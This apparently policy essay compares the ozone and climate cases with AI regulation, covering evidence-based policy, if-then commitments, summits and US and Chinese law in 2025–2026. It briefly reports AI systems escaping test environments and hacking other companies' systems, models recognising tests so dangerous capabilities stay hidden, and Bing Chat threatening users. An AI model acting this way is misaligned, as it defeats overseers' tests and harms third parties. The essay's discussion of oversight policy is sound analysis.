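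Scientific agreement is not enough to make a government act, but it can shape what governments do once they want to act. After the Paris Agreement, governments asked the IPCC what it would take to limit warming to 1.5 °C. The IPCC answered in 2018 that net carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach zero around the middle of the century, and in 2019 Britain wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law. Emissions growth has also slowed, from nearly 3% a year in the 2000s to under 1% a year in the decade to 2024. Cheaper solar panels and slower growth in China's coal use explain much of that. Climate policy helped make the panels cheap, but so did Chinese industrial policy, and nobody can say how much emissions would have grown without scientific agreement.

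### The ozone treaty came before the proof

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, is the usual example of governments listening to scientists. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up into the stratosphere. Sunlight would then break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because ozone blocks ultraviolet light, losing it would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 based on this prediction, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

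In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted a hole there, and researchers disagreed about its cause. Some blamed CFCs, some thought winds had shifted, and others suspected the solar cycle.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Researchers were still flying aircraft from southern Chile through the Antarctic ozone hole, and two weeks later they announced that ozone was low where chlorine compounds were high. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, made up of more than 100 scientists, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. Nine days later DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. Governments meeting in London in 1990 replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

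Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could explain it. But they could rely on a 1986 international assessment, in which about 150 scientists concluded that ozone would decline if CFC production kept growing. Scientists therefore agreed before the treaty that ozone would decline and how, but agreed on the cause of the hole only afterward. Pearce and his co-authors, who doubt that governments wait for scientific consensus, credit the treaty to the shock of the hole instead. The hole may well have alarmed ministers even if their delegates never discussed it.

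Several other things made it easier to agree on the Montreal Protocol. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, but said in 1986 that it could have them in about five years if regulation created a market. Rich countries also expected to gain far more from avoided cancers than they would spend. The treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and required a review of the science at least every four years, so that governments could start with a modest cut and deepen it later.

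Climate negotiators had few of these advantages, since fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy and thousands of companies produce them. AI falls between the two cases. Like CFCs, the most advanced models are made by a handful of companies. But those models are central to some of these companies' business, no safer substitute is available, and the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind the other.

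### Why more research can prolong a dispute

In 2004 the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* that governments are often wrong to expect research to settle a political fight. Nature is so complicated that researchers can study the same problem from many angles and get different but sound results. People who disagree about values can each pick the results that suit them. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research gives both sides more to pick from and often uncovers new uncertainties.

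One of Sarewitz's examples is the spread of genes from modified maize into traditional varieties in Mexico. Ecologists, who study how small changes disturb whole systems, tended to see a danger, while plant geneticists, who think of genes as things that breeders move around for a purpose, tended not to, though neither group was inventing its claims. Sarewitz wants people to argue openly about their values, reach a political decision, and then use science to carry it out and check the results.

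The gap between American parties on climate change grew while the IPCC was becoming more certain, which fits Sarewitz's argument. The CFC dispute fits it less well, because the measurements of 1987 and 1988 ended the debate about the ozone hole. Sarewitz could reply that little was at stake by then, since DuPont could sell the substitutes.

The better answer to Sarewitz is that agreed facts limit what people can reasonably say, even if they don't determine what people should do. Climate scientists agree that warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. A minister who accepts this can still say that coal is worth the damage, but she can't reasonably say that warming would stop if emissions stayed at today's level. Two people who disagree about whether the damage is worth it are arguing about values, as Sarewitz wants, and the science helped them reach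 that argument.

Even measuring the risk from AI accurately would not settle what governments should do. If researchers agreed that the chance of extinction was 2%, some people would want to stop development at once, and others would want to continue for the sake of new medicines or for fear that a rival country would build the technology first.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Policymakers who act early may introduce ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious damage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adopted the same phrase in July and warned that it might be too late to act on the evidence by the time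 it exists.

Rules can become outdated, and they can be hard to undo. Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. In climate policy, the US Congress greatly expanded a requirement in 2007 to blend ethanol into petrol, partly to cut emissions. Some researchers have since estimated that maize ethanol is no better for the climate than petrol. Others dispute this, but the requirement remains, and farmers who grow the maize defend it.

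Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes that evidence harder to get. They give several reasons to think the existing evidence is incomplete. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. A good safety record can also mislead when failures are rare and severe, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on its tenth flight.

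They also show that the demand for more evidence before action is an old one. They print three unattributed passages that make this demand and invite readers to guess who wrote them. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. The passages sound alike, but the likeness doesn't establish whether the 2024 letter was wrong, because honest people also ask for evidence, and sometimes the danger turns out to be small.

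Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process rules govern how developers go about it, as nutrition labelling requirements do. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, such as registering large models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, the creation of a government institute to study AI risks.

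They argue that voluntary disclosure won't achieve the same result, because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault can later help someone suing the company. If every developer had to document its risks, none would gain by staying ignorant.

The case for waiting is strongest for substantive rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can calibrate an estimate of extinction risk without past cases, so governments shouldn't act on such numbers. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only when we know what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. His firm invests in AI companies, but the question of what AI adds is fair, and Bommasani reports that experts broadly accept it as the right one for open models. The EU's experience also shows what can go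 wrong when lawmakers act before the technical work is done. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, but the standards that companies needed to follow them were late. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU has postponed those duties by 16 months.

These arguments are weaker against process rules, though Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the cost of a registration rule "practically negligible". Paperwork is a bigger burden for a small company than for Google, and a report doesn't protect anyone if no official has the skill to read it.

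In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made AI developers liable for some catastrophes, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended transparency and incident reporting without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This may be the clearest case so far of an expert assessment leading to a law on advanced AI.

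### Rules that don't depend on the size of the danger

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction can still want developers to report incidents, such as an AI system breaking into another company's computers. Such reports cover only what has already happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which tries to set out only what AI researchers widely accept, asks policymakers to seek more transparency and reporting from developers. At a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, officials, company staff and researchers warned that reports will be hard to compare if each government collects them differently. California and New York have therefore coordinated their definitions of an incident.

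The participants also generally agreed on the need for independent testing beyond the governments' own AI safety institutes. Several thought testers should assess models continuously, partly to catch unanticipated problems. Independent testers are less likely to overrate a company's product, but they face the same technical problems as the company. The British government's AI institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that it is often unclear what a result means. A model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology probably won't help anyone make a weapon, but one that can might not help either, since making a weapon takes more than answers.

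In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises in advance to take a stated precaution if a model is observed to have a certain dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm needs extra safeguards. If a model could open up unprecedented new routes, the company is supposed to halt development until its safeguards meet a higher standard. A sceptic who thinks nobody will reach the trigger for decades can accept such a rule because she doesn't expect it to constrain anyone soon, and someone who expects the trigger to be reached next year can accept it too.

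At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The commitments have had some effect. That year, several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models as a precaution, after saying they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

But the companies wrote the triggers, run most of the tests and decide whether a result counts. Bengio and colleagues say there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so a dangerous model might stay below a trigger in testing that it could otherwise cross. Jackson and colleagues note that European law, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open.

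People who want an international treaty have the same difficulty in choosing a number. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals in which oversight would begin once training passes a set amount of computing power. The thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposals also differ on who has to prove what. Under some, governments must show that a model is dangerous before stopping it, while under others developers must show that it is safe. Which approach people prefer will depend largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is, so if-then rules only postpone the argument about the size of the risk.

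### Summits and the Geneva dialogue

Governments have so far agreed on declarations much more readily than on rules. At Bletchley in 2023 they recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and at Seoul in 2024 they obtained promises from AI companies. Later hosts broadened the subject, and the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley was followed by an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 and an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The United States, China and 84 other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

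The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days after the UN AI Panel published its preliminary report. The panel made no recommendations, but Secretary-General António Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The United States, which had voted against appointing the panel, took part at working level, and its delegate talked about AI adoption and economic growth.

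Before the meeting, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most kinds of contributor ranked safety first. Only governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computers, data and skills to use AI. This is close to what Sarewitz would predict. A minister in a country with few data centres can accept every finding in the panel's report and still think that missing out on AI is the greater danger. Some people Tanner and colleagues heard from thought the dialogue had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

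### The United States and China

The American government's position changed several times during 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. In practice the government has gone further. Tanner and colleagues mention that it put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

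Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Even so, his task force has since told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

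Congress moved slowly until the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That week, two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Roll Call ran the headline *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

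By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What is distinctive |
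|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (two Democrats and a Republican) | Government staff working inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions |

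The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, and it is still a discussion draft. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues, who support strong legislation, call that a very long wait. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump could still veto a bill.

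The bill's sponsors have mostly explained it by pointing to events. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer mentions both recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Experts had been giving such warnings since 2023 without prompting bills like these, so the incidents were probably the deciding factor, as the ozone hole may have been in 1987. The warnings still mattered because they gave lawmakers an explanation of what had gone wrong and some measures to propose.

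China regulated earlier and more directly. Between 2022 and 2023 it introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and it requires developers to register models with the government and label AI-generated content. Participants in the July meeting noted that Chinese AI law uses the same categories of risk as the international safety reports, namely misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Chinese lawmakers seem to have borrowed from a scientific assessment without any public campaign. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese officials would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI.

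More recent signs suggest that some already do. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The party's leaders use the journal to tell officials which issues to think about, though the essay itself is not policy.

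China presents itself abroad as the partner of countries that want to build their own AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to base in Shanghai. No Western country signed, and few African ones did. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in their meeting saw the organization as more for show than a source of clear commitments. The participants also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an openly released model causes an incident.
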